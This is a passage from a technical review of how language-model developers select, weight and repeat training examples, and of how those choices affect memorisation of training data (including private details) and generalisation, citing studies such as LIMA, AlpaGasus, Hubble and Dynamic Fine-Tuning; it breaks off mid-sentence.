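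Most of the selection methods tested did worse than this balanced random selection, but one did clearly better. It starts with a few dozen to a few hundred examples of the tasks the developer cares about. Software then picks the examples in the pool that are closest to these in meaning, for each task in turn. This method averaged 50.9, about the same as training on all 5.8 million examples. It also beat the mix people put together for Tülu 2, which averaged 49.5.

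The method measures relevance more than quality. Its starting examples were also of the same kind as the test questions, which gave it an advantage. To check how much this mattered, Ivison and colleagues started instead from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and still got 50.4. But when they repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and a pool built from the sources of Tülu 3, the Arena Hard version averaged only 67.3. Balanced random selection averaged 74.7, and the version that started from the tests' own examples averaged 76.1.

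### Style and checkable skills

LIMA's results are about which answers people prefer, and people can come to prefer a model's answers without any change in what the model can do. In AlpaGasus, people chose the filtered model's answers nearly twice as often as the unfiltered model's, but the filtered 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.12 points higher on HumanEval, a difference of less than one of the coding test's 164 problems. Its MMLU score fell from 47.9 to 46.1. Compared with training on the same number of random examples, filtering raised all four benchmark scores by 0.3 to 1.1 points.

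Ivison and colleagues' results show how far preference scores and skill scores can diverge. In the table, a model judge grades AlpacaEval responses, while a program can check answers to GSM8K and HumanEval. All the models are versions of Llama 2 7B trained on about 326,000 examples.

| How the examples were chosen | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random selection | 43.2 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 47.5 |
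| Hardest instructions to follow | 57.4 | 21.8 | 27.7 | 35.7 |
| Similar to Arena Hard requests | 59.4 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 50.4 |
| Similar to the tests | 45.6 | 35.2 | 35.1 | 50.9 |

Choosing the hardest instructions improved AlpacaEval by 14 points and did not improve maths. It also reduced the score on a reading test from 88 to 17, which accounts for much of the low average. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have missed this and judged the selection excellent. Choosing examples similar to the tests improved maths by 13 points and AlpacaEval slightly. Selection can therefore improve checkable skills, but only if the chosen examples involve those skills.

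The full results from Xia and colleagues allow a more direct test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. If fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities, 10,000 examples should do about as much as a million. The table compares models trained on OpenHermes, with the scores for random selection averaged over the five sets. IFEval tests how well models follow instructions.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | 10,000 at random | All the data |
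|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, IFEval | 19.4 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 55.1 | 57.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, HumanEval | 37.6 | 45.7 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 65.3 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, IFEval | 28.8 | 36.1 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 72.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, HumanEval | 55.7 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2 7B, MMLU | 70.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |

Most of these results fit the hypothesis. Llama 3 got 86% of its improvement in following instructions from the first 10,000 examples. General knowledge, which MMLU measures, didn't improve with any amount of data. Qwen2 gained 10 points in maths from 10,000 random examples and nothing more from the other million. It had probably learned the maths in pretraining and only needed to learn how to present it.

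Llama 3's maths score was an exception, rising by 2 points with 10,000 examples and by 18 with the full dataset. Quantity alone can't explain this, because training on all the WildChat conversations raised the score to only 56.9. Llama 3 seems to have learned a good deal from MetaMath, a large set of worked maths problems included in OpenHermes. However, MetaMath consists partly of rewritten GSM8K training questions, so some of the gain may come from practice with very similar questions.

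The evidence on code is mixed. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, 10,000 examples gave Llama 3 nearly all the improvement it would get. Pandia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B did less well with 12,500 examples from Tülu 3 than with the full 50,000. It solved 37.5% of the HumanEval problems when the 12,500 were selected at random, 40.2% when the selection covered all the clusters, and 45.9% after training on the full set. On MMLU, 2,500 well-spread examples worked as well as the full set.

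So LIMA's explanation holds for style, format and skills a model already has. A weaker model can still learn maths or code during fine-tuning, but it may need many more than a thousand examples.

### When careful selection is worth the effort

How a developer chooses examples matters less as the selection grows. If two people each choose 80% of a collection, their selections must share at least three-quarters of their examples, so the resulting models can't differ much. If each chooses 1%, the selections may have nothing in common. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding examples for a particular task and found that the best methods' advantage shrank as the selections grew.

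But selection itself takes computing power, which favors larger selections. Software has to process the whole pool whether the developer wants ten thousand examples or a million. Ivison and colleagues found that their similarity method beat balanced random selection at every size, but was worth the extra computing only for selections of about 326,000 examples or more. For a smaller selection, the developer could do better by using the same computing power to train on more random examples. This matters less if a shortage of good examples, rather than of computing power, limits training.

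A strong model also needs less new data, and training it on more conversations of middling quality can apparently make it worse. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) took versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that their developers had already fine-tuned, and compared training them on 10,000 random examples with training them on the full datasets of 52,000 to 100,000. The full datasets were better by 1.1 to 1.6 points for the lower-scoring model, but the random samples were better by 0.7 to 2.7 points for the higher-scoring one.

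Li and colleagues, whose two-stage method selects whole conversations, saw a related pattern when they tested three older methods designed for single replies. On Llama 3 8B, the older methods had average ranks of 4.9 to 5.6 among the ten options, clearly better than random selection's 6.9. On the newer Qwen3 8B, they ranked from 5.3 to 6.2, on either side of random selection's 5.6.

Stronger models don't always gain less, though. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for whole recipes for preparing a dataset instead of ranking examples by one score. On reasoning tests, the recipes beat training on all the data by 1.8 points for a 1-billion-parameter model, 3.4 for a 1.5-billion one and 3.7 for a 3-billion one. The three models come from two families and are all small, so this is weak evidence of a trend. The recipes did less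 well on separate tests about graphs, where the full dataset was still better for the smallest model.

How much filtering helps probably depends most on the quality of the original pool. If 40% of the pool's answers are wrong, a perfect filter raises the share of correct answers from 60% to 100%. If only 5% are wrong, it can add at most 5 percentage points, and a filter that also skews the mix of topics can easily do more harm than good. AlpaGasus started from a dataset in which ChatGPT scored more than four-fifths of the replies below 4.5 out of 5, so there was plenty to remove.

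Selecting the best examples can help even when the data comes from a better model. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) used Alpaca-GPT4, which has prompts similar to Alpaca's but replies from GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral model both did better on nearly all tests after training on a selected 10% of the dataset than after training on all of it. The method chose examples that helped a model with other difficult tasks when included in its prompt, so it selected for usefulness as well as correctness.

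## How extra weight affects memorisation

Each extra copy of a good example raises the chance that the model memorises it word for word. Developers usually make only a few extra copies of good web pages, and these seem to add little memorisation. Models are more likely to memorise conversations, because developers use them late in training, in much smaller datasets and often several times.

### How researchers measure it

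The most direct test of memorisation is extraction, in which researchers split a training text in two, give the model the first part as a prompt and check whether it continues with exactly the second part. A long, unusual match is strong evidence of memorisation. But a model can produce predictable text without having memorised it, and the test misses memorised text if the model changes a single word.

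A more sensitive test compares the model's loss on texts it trained on with its loss on texts it didn't. Both groups need to be random samples from the same source, since otherwise one may simply be easier to predict. Researchers often report the result as the probability that a random training text has a lower loss than a random unseen one. A value of 0.5 means the loss distinguishes the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

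Neither test shows how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it. To find out, researchers train a second model on the same data minus that text:

`memorisation = (loss without the text - loss with it) / loss without the text`

If a sentence has a loss of 1.0 for the second model and 0.6 for the first, the score is 0.4. Training a new model for every text would take far too much computation, so researchers leave out whole groups of texts at once, as Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*.

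Different measures of memorisation can give opposite results. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B on strings from an artificial language and followed a common string, a less common one and a rare one. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the model memorised the common string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rare one last, after 12. The order reversed when they judged memorisation against a model trained without the string. Common strings share most of their patterns with other strings, so a model can learn to predict them without seeing them. A stock phrase such as "Let me know if you have any other questions" would similarly look memorised on the first measure but probably not on the second.

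### Repeats, model size and timing

Researchers have long linked repeated text to memorisation. According to Xiong and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training examples from GPT-2 in 2021. The following year, Lee and colleagues reported that models produced a tenth as much memorised text when duplicates were removed from their training data. Kandpal and colleagues found that memorisation rises faster than the number of copies, and that models seldom memorise text with few copies. Several teams found that larger models memorise more.

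Much of this work looked at copies that happened to be in the data. A text that appears 100 times on the web may also be simple or famous, so it is hard to tell how much the repetition itself matters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, solved this by assigning the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions into web text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The inserted copies made up only 0.08% of the 100-billion-token dataset.

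The table shows the loss test results for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the probability that an inserted text has a lower loss than a similar text left out of the model's training data.

| Copies | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
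| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this test, memorisation is barely detectable after one copy of a text and unmistakable after 64. Training set size also matters. With the same number of copies, the model trained on 100 billion tokens memorised more than the one trained on 500 billion, because each text made up a larger share of its training. After 16 copies in the smaller collection, the 8-billion-parameter model could almost always pick out a missing detail from a biography when given the rest. The larger model also needed fewer copies than the smaller one.

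Wei and colleagues also tested timing by training 1-billion-parameter models on the inserted texts during only part of the run. The finished model had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. The team therefore recommends putting sensitive text early in training. Developers who save their best data for last make any personal details in it more likely to stay in the model.

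*Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why so many repeats are necessary. It breaks down how the loss on memorised texts changed during the training of Pythia, a family of open models. Training on a text lowers its loss, but later training on other material partly undoes the change. A text that appears many times can be relearned faster than the model forgets it. A text seen near the end of training is followed by little other material that could cause forgetting.

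*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests upsampling by quality directly. The Pythia models it studies trained on the Pile, whose creators included the sources they thought best, such as Wikipedia, up to three times, and held back a random part of each source. The paper compares training documents with held-back ones, taking up to 1,000 from each source. For Pythia 6.9B, the differences were generally small on four measures, including exact continuation of the text. The comparison is between up to three copies and none, so the effect of going from one copy to three is presumably smaller still. But these averages could hide a few documents that the model did memorise.

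Olmo 3's limit of seven copies is probably fairly safe for the same reason. In Hubble, exact copying of Wikipedia passages began to appear at 16 copies, well above that limit, and Olmo 3's pretraining data is more than ten times as large as Hubble's. But Olmo 3's biggest model has 32 billion parameters, which would raise the risk.

The same reasoning is much less reassuring for fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining data and that developers often go through them several times, which leaves a much stronger trace of each example. An average conversation in Olmo 3 Think's fine-tuning set is about one part in 2.3 million of that stage, while a single copy of an average text inserted into Hubble's smaller collection is about one part in a billion. The conversation's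 share is over 400 times as large, and it comes at the end of training, when the model has the least time to forget it. This comparison is rough because fine-tuning usually has a lower learning rate.

### Wording and facts

A model can store a text's wording, the facts in it, or both. With real facts, it is hard to tell which, because the model may have learned them elsewhere. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4o invent events and write about them. For each event, it produced a fact sheet, questions about the details, and documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. The tests used only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the documents.

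The team then continued training Llama and Gemma models on a mix of 5% fiction and 95% web text, repeating the fiction many times. They tested whether the models had memorised the wording by checking if they could produce the last 50 tokens of a document. They tested whether the models had learned facts with multiple-choice questions that were not in the training data.

When fiction had a moderate weight, the models got better at both the questions and predicting unseen documents for roughly the first 500 steps, which is fewer than five passes through the documents. With many more passes, they learned to recite the training documents and got worse at predicting unseen ones. When fiction made up 50% or 100% of the mix, the models went straight to reciting, without that early improvement.

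The fact sheets gave the worst results. The models learned to predict them almost perfectly, but training on them improved the question scores less than training on the documents did. This may be because a clean list of facts is a poor way to teach a language model, or because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the models trained on each one more often. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

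The question scores rose almost as much for events missing from the training data as for events in it. The documents may overlap more than the team intended, or the models may have learned what sort of answer GPT-4o tends to invent. Only the small gap between the two groups is clear evidence that the models stored facts.

The Hubble experiments give better evidence that varied wording helps. Wei and colleagues trained some models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. At high repeat counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at giving personal details when prompted with only a name. Rewording a conversation may therefore stop a model from reciting it, but does not protect its private facts. The approach also failed with exam questions, because models trained on paraphrases could not answer the originals.

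### When a small source goes unlearned

In the results so far, more weight has led to more memorisation, though a few copies have only a slight effect. But a model may learn almost none of the facts in a small source until that source passes a certain share of the training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, worded differently each time. They trained models from scratch on 32 billion tokens, then asked them to fill in the facts.

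A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about the people in 320,000 biographies when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of its training data. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, got almost nothing right at shares of up to 30%, then 80% right at a share of 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed the same kind of jump.

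Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With the share at 20%, the smallest of these models still had close to zero accuracy after training on each biography about 3,000 times. The 410-million-parameter model also learned almost nothing after about 200 repeats.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited capacity of a model. It can't use the same capacity both to store biographies and to predict web text. Training lowers the total loss, so it favours whichever use lowers the loss more. Storing a rare fact lowers it too little. As the biographies' share of the training data rises, storing each one lowers the loss more, until it becomes the better use of capacity. The biographies all appear equally often, so they reach that point together, which makes the change sudden. The change may be more gradual in a real collection, where some facts are much more common than others.

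A larger model has capacity to spare after learning the most useful patterns in web text, so its threshold is lower, which is why this result doesn't conflict with Hubble. A biography with 16 copies in Hubble's smaller collection made up roughly one part in 64 million of the training data, and the 8-billion-parameter model still learned its details. In the mix with a 20% share, each biography made up one part in 1.6 million, about 40 times as much, but the 70-million-parameter model, less than a hundredth the size, learned none of their details. The thresholds of 30% or 40% therefore don't show what a commercial model would need.

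However, these results suggest that small trial runs can be misleading, such as those the Olmo 3 team ran with 30-million-parameter models to choose its web topics. If a small but valuable source is below the threshold for a model that size, the trial will show no benefit, even though a large model might learn a great deal from it.

The researchers suggest two ways to get a small source over the threshold without giving it a larger share: dropping some of the facts so that the rest appear more often, or adding short rewritten versions that state the same facts in fewer tokens. Both helped models memorise far more of the biographies, including real ones from Wikipedia. With the first method, models learned more facts even though the developer had removed some from the training data.

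### What models memorise from conversations

The best evidence on memorisation of conversations comes from open models, because outsiders can compare their output with the training data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) had OLMo 2 13B generate many examples in the style of its fine-tuning data. They then searched the 939,000 prompts and replies in the real dataset for the closest match to each example.

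The team found almost no memorisation when it compared texts character by character, but at least ten times as much when it compared their meaning. In one case, the model produced a multiple-choice maths question with the same problem, correct answer and nearly the same working as a training example, but with different wrong answers. The two texts were 99% alike by meaning but only 70% alike by characters, which was too low to count as a match. The model was more likely to reproduce examples if the dataset contained several versions of them or if similar ones had appeared in earlier stages of training.

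Similarity of meaning is a looser standard than exact copying, because a model that has learned what school maths questions look like could produce a near match without having stored any particular question. The team didn't check how many matches a model without that training would produce. Still, OLMo 2 7B did about as well on most tests after fine-tuning on the generated examples as after fine-tuning on the real data, though its score for following instructions was 50 instead of 66.

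The team also recovered questions from a model's reinforcement learning data, some of them word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards the model's answers and doesn't train it to reproduce the questions. After training, the model was more likely to produce many of the questions, with the probability in some cases rising from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier study of code models, by Pappu and colleagues, that found little sign of such memorisation. That study also found that what a model memorised in fine-tuning usually survived later reinforcement learning.

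Most of this data consists of exercises rather than personal chats. For Hubble, Wei and colleagues used dialogues from Personachat, in which people play invented characters, and gave each speaker a random username. With 64 copies of each dialogue in the smaller training collection, the 8-billion-parameter model could pick the right username for a character description from ten options 34% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Given a username, it did little better than chance at picking the description. So the model had memorised the chats but had mostly not linked them to what the speaker was like.

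Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, studied assistants for tasks such as booking a restaurant. These models learn to write a short record of the user's request, with details such as the place, the time and a phone number. The researchers generated many such records and picked the ones most likely to be real. In the best case, 67% of the single details and 26% of the complete records they picked were in the training data. When they already knew part of a record, the best results rose to 100% for single details and over 70% for complete records. These figures show how often the best guesses were right, not how much of the training data the model had stored.

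One cause was hidden repetition. Developers often turn a conversation into one training example per turn, each including all the earlier turns. A phone number that the user gives in the second turn of an eight-turn booking can then appear in seven examples, even though the conversation has been used only once. Training on the whole conversation as a single example avoids this.

The user's own words usually have a weight of zero in fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't memorise them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that it sometimes does. They fine-tuned models on about 26,000 German hospital reports in which patients' names appeared only in the input, then gave the models the text before a name and the name's first letter.

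Llama 3.2 1B completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, although many were repeats and the number of different names stayed at 15. Llama 3.1 8B's count fell from 83 to 48. The fine-tuned model was also generally more confident about the names. A weight of zero on the input therefore reduces the risk without removing it, at least for small models. How often a name appeared in the reports explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it, so repeat counts are less predictive here than in Hubble.

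Testing a chatbot in its normal format may also underestimate what it has stored. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) measured how likely models were to continue a training text, with and without the marker that opens the assistant's turn placed before the continuation. Adding the marker sharply reduced the measured memorisation. The models still stored the text, but the marker prompts a model to answer a message instead of continuing it.

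### Loss weighting without repeats

Nearly all this evidence concerns repeated examples. Multiplying an example's loss by 5 gives it the same average influence as five copies, but may not lead to the same amount of memorisation. Five copies spread through training let the model relearn a text each time it starts to forget it. A single example with five times the loss produces one large update, which later training can gradually undo. If the example comes near the end of training, there may be little difference.

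Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, tested loss weights for memorisation, but they gave the weights to tokens rather than to whole examples. Each token's weight depends on how often it appears in its own text and how rare it is in other recent texts:

`weight = count in this text * (ln((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1)`

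Here `N` is the number of recent texts and `n` is the number that contain the token. The software then scales the weights so that they average 1. With 128 recent texts, a word that appears once in a text has a weight of 5.2 before scaling if no other text contains it, and 1 if every other text does. The weights are meant to make the model learn mainly what a text is about instead of its exact phrasing. The formula doesn't always do that, because a "the" that appears five times in a text gets a weight of 5, nearly the same as the rare word.

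To measure the effect, the team hid 100 passages, each repeated ten times, among 20,000 other texts. It then prompted the models with the start of each passage and measured the longest run of tokens they copied from the rest. Across five models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, weighting shortened this run by 14% on average. In these tests, the team trained only a small set of parameters added to each model. When it trained all the parameters of the smallest model, weighting shortened the average run by 58%, from 8.3 tokens to 3.5.

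So loss weights can change how much a model memorises even when the number of repeats stays the same. But every passage in this experiment had ten copies, and none got extra weight for its quality. It is unclear whether giving good conversations five times the loss weight, without repeating them, would make a model memorise them as much as five copies would. Few studies, if any, seem to have tested this directly.

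### Keeping the benefit of repeats

Removing every duplicate reduces memorisation, but the model also loses whatever it would have gained from seeing good text again. Developers could instead let the model train on repeats and delete the memorised text afterwards, but this is difficult. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on 20,000 short stories plus 100 others that they repeated 128 times each. When they tried to find and switch off the neurons that had stored the repeated stories, the model also became worse at predicting other stories. Strings of random tokens were easier to remove, probably because a model stores natural stories in the same neurons it uses for language in general.

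One solution is to decide in advance which neurons will store memorised text. Each text has an identifier, which switches on a particular set of neurons whenever the model trains on that text. Those neurons mostly stay off for other texts, while the rest of the network trains on everything. Patterns that many texts share build up in the rest of the network, because each new text reinforces them. The details of a single text fade there between repeats, but they survive in the text's own neurons, which other texts rarely overwrite. After training, the developer switches off the neurons assigned to particular texts.

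The team tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on web text that included some repeated stories. After ordinary training, loss was about 200 times lower on the repeated stories than on unseen ones. With the new method, switching off the special neurons closed more than half of this gap. Models trained with the new method predicted unseen text as well as ordinary models did, and better than models trained without the repeated stories.

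The method only reduces memorisation, since up to half of the gap remained. It also needs every copy of a text to have the same identifier. It still worked when up to 10% of the identifiers were wrong, but real collections contain many near-copies, and it isn't clear which of those should share an identifier. If a useful fact appears in only one repeated conversation, switching off that conversation's neurons could also delete the fact. The method is therefore better suited to teaching a model a way of answering from good conversations than to making it remember what they contain.

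Memorisation-aware training, a method from Ghosh and colleagues, adjusts how often each text is repeated during training. Once the model has learned a text and is likely to start memorising it, the software shows it less often and uses the time for texts that are still hard for the model. In their experiments, this reduced memorisation and made performance on new text more even, and often better on average. They studied 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, mostly using artificial languages, where they could control exactly what there was to learn, and ran further checks on natural text.

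Stopping training early also can't prevent all memorisation without making the model worse. The same experiments showed that models begin to memorise some strings before they have finished learning the language.

Its rule is also nearly the opposite of ReSURE's, which gives surprising conversations less weight. In an artificial language, every string is correct, so it makes sense to spend more time on the hard ones. Real chats contain errors, though, which a developer would need to filter out first.

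## How extra weight affects generalisation

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a language model could train on the same text about four times and do almost as well as with fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, and four became a common rule of thumb. Later experiments suggest that the right number varies. One small model kept improving for more than a hundred passes over a set of maths problems, while others got noticeably worse when repeats made up only a tenth of their training.

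*Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicting earlier results on repeating training data. Microsoft's Phi-4 gained from up to 12 passes over model-written text, while SmolLM2 stopped improving early when its developers repeated maths data about ten times. The four-pass rule also comes from experiments that repeated everything equally, whereas a developer who upsamples good conversations repeats only some examples.

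### When repeats take up a tenth of training

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) examines uneven repetition. The team trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages. In each run with repeats, 90% of the tokens came from documents the model saw once, and 10% came from a separate pool of documents it saw many times.

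Repeated text always made up 10% of the training tokens, so repeating it more often meant drawing on a smaller pool of documents. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, including 688 million tokens of repeated text. These could be 69 million tokens seen ten times, or 688,000 tokens seen a thousand times. The team chose the repeated documents at random, shuffled the copies into the other text, and measured the loss on held-out pages.

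The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, which was about 1,400 copies of a pool of roughly 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and about 155 copies of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. Repeating a large pool a few times did less harm, and repeating a tiny pool a great many times generally did less harm too. The length of training made little difference to which repeat count was worst.

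At its highest, the held-out loss was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repeats. To find out how much computing this wasted, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the runs without repeats:

`loss = 2.365 + 664,700 / compute^0.317`

Here `compute` is the number of calculations in training, and 2.365 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing. For the largest model, the curve gives a loss of about 2.93 without repeats, and the worst repeat count raised it to about 3.0. The increase is larger than it looks, because more computing can reduce only the part of the loss above 2.365, and that part grew by about a seventh. A model trained without repeats could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computing.

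| Parameters | Computing wasted at the worst repeat count |
|---|---|
| 34 million | 19% |
| 48 million | 19% |
| 63 million | 21% |
| 93 million | 21% |
| 153 million | 26% |
| 344 million | 33% |

The repeats used only 10% of the computing. If the models had simply learned nothing from them, only about that much would have been wasted. The actual loss was larger, so the repeats must have made the models worse at predicting other text.

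### Why the middle is worst

The team found the same pattern in linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding the results. Suppose a regression predicts house prices from floor area and the number of rooms, but not the view. Across many different houses, the effects of good and bad views roughly cancel out. But if one house with a sea view appears 100 times, so does the extra value from its view, and the regression wrongly attributes that value to floor area or the number of rooms.

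If the unexplained part of each price has variance `v`, the total for `r` houses is:

`variance for r different houses = r * v`

`variance for r copies of one house = r^2 * v`

With 100 copies, the variance is 100 times as large as with 100 different houses.

A few copies have little influence on the regression. If a handful of houses appear a huge number of times, the regression can fit them almost exactly and still have enough flexibility to fit the others. The damage is worst in between, when the repeated houses have a lot of influence but there are too many of them to fit without distorting other predictions. The more features a regression has, the larger the pool of repeated houses that harms it most, and the same pattern appeared in larger language models. The peak in damage therefore doesn't require anything peculiar to language models, though this doesn't prove that they go wrong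 for the same reason.

The trend in the worst repeat count is harder to apply to commercial models:

`worst repeat count = 23.1 billion / parameters^0.96`

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the formula gives about 8 copies, uncomfortably close to Olmo 3's limit of seven. But the largest model tested was only a twentieth of that size. Above roughly 60 billion parameters, the formula gives less than one copy, which makes no sense, and the team doesn't treat it as a precise prediction for very large models. The team also ran each combination of settings only once, and estimated wasted computing from a curve fitted to six runs.

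More importantly, the repeated documents were no better than the rest, so extra copies couldn't improve the average quality of the text. Olmo 3, by contrast, repeats only its better pages. When Fang and colleagues used up to four copies of the best pages, their 7-billion-parameter models scored about the same as with one copy, so a few copies of good text don't necessarily do visible harm at that size.

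### Giving the model time to forget

Zuo and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on 800 million tokens of maths problems and solutions, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary web text. They kept the data in the same order on each pass, so each problem recurred after a fixed interval. They then tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| Tokens in one pass | Share of web text | Passes before maths accuracy peaked |
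|---|---|---|
| 850 million | 6% | About 30 |
| 950 million | 16% | About 125 |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | About 175 |

Doubling the longest pass again, to 3.2 billion tokens, made little further difference.

The researchers attribute this to forgetting. In a separate run without repeats, the model predicted text it had recently seen better than new text, but most of this advantage disappeared after training on another 1 to 5 billion tokens. Repeating a problem the model still remembers teaches it little and encourages overfitting, but once the model has mostly forgotten the problem, it can learn from it again. When each pass through the data was 4 billion tokens long, the held-out loss fell about as fast as it did with fresh text, although a limited collection can't supply the variety of an unlimited one.

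The longer passes also contained more web text, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of spacing from that of variety. Variety clearly mattered, because adding 6% web text gave far better maths results than training on maths alone, even though it lengthened each pass by only 50 million tokens. The team calls its results preliminary, since they cover one small model and one subject.

In these experiments, 125 passes helped, whereas about 155 copies did the most harm to Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model. The repeated maths collection was about 180 times as large as the pool in that worst case, and the model trained on it was less than a third of the size of theirs, so it had much more to learn and less room to memorise it. The tests also differed, since Zuo and colleagues tested the subject they were repeating, while Chudnovsky and colleagues measured how well models predicted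 web pages in general. A model could get better at maths and worse at predicting news articles in the same run.

### Extra copies of hard examples

The choice of examples to repeat matters in fine-tuning too. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that models tend to learn simple patterns first. For example, a model may learn to predict the usual wording of a percentage problem long before it can work out which number the percentage applies to. Predicting the wording lowers its loss quickly, so there is less pressure to learn the reasoning.

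Sharpness-aware minimisation is an existing training method that looks for parameter settings where small changes don't raise the loss much. The researchers proved that, in a simplified model, the method spreads learning more evenly between simple and complex patterns. But a version designed for language models took about six times as long as ordinary training, so they tried to get a similar effect by upsampling hard examples instead.

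To find these, they briefly trained a 70-million-parameter model on MathInstruct, a collection of 262,000 maths problems with answers, and recorded the loss on each example at five points during training. They then sorted the examples into two groups by how the loss changed. About 38% fell into the group with the higher loss, and they gave these examples extra weight when fine-tuning four larger models with 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters.

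All four models improved on average across a range of maths tests, with relative gains of up to 18%, enough to raise a score of 40% to about 47%. The weaker models improved most. Upsampling the same number of random examples had almost no effect, and upsampling easy ones made the model worse, so the benefit didn't come from longer training alone.

The team also had a language model write new versions of the hard problems. These helped less than exact copies, perhaps because only about half of them were hard. Using both worked best.

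This seems to contradict Xia and colleagues, whose model did very badly in maths when they trained it on the 10,000 examples with the highest loss. But they discarded everything else, which changed the mix of topics, while Gangavarapu and colleagues kept all the easy examples. MathInstruct also consists of maths solutions, where a high loss is less likely to mean a wrong reply than in real chats.

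In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the best level of difficulty for training examples rose with the amount of data. They measured difficulty by the length of the worked solution, and trained maths models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on between 1,000 and 128,000 examples. Removing the hardest tenth of the examples helped when the dataset was small, and removing the easiest tenth helped when it was large.

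Experiments with artificial maths problems suggested why. Models trained only on easy problems got better at those but worse at hard ones. Models trained on too few very hard problems got worse at everything, because they didn't learn a method that worked, even on new problems of the same difficulty. More examples fixed the second failure but not the first.

Upsampling gives hard examples more weight without adding new ones, so the results of Liu and colleagues suggest caution about upsampling a very small set of hard examples. However, their study varied the number of different examples, not the number of copies.

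### Why imitation can generalise poorly

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce a particular reply, even though most questions have many good ones. If a model would start a correct solution with "First" but the training reply starts with "Let", the loss penalises the difference in the same way as a wrong number. A model that learns to match the wording instead of the method may fail when the problem changes.

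Chu and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning in 2025. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), imitation lowered scores on unfamiliar variants of the tasks by 8% to 80%, while reinforcement learning raised them by 3% to 61%. The pattern was the same when the imitated replies included mistakes, which suggests that the training method caused the difference rather than the quality of the data. Imitation was still useful before reinforcement learning because it taught models a stable answer format.

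### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to improve imitation by changing the weight of each token. The usual loss is `-ln p`, where `p` is the probability the model gives the token. Its gradient is `1/p` times the gradient of `-p`, a factor of 2 when `p` is 0.5 and 100 when `p` is 0.01. The researchers interpret this factor as an accidental reward for matching unlikely tokens.

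Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels the factor by multiplying each token's loss by its current probability:

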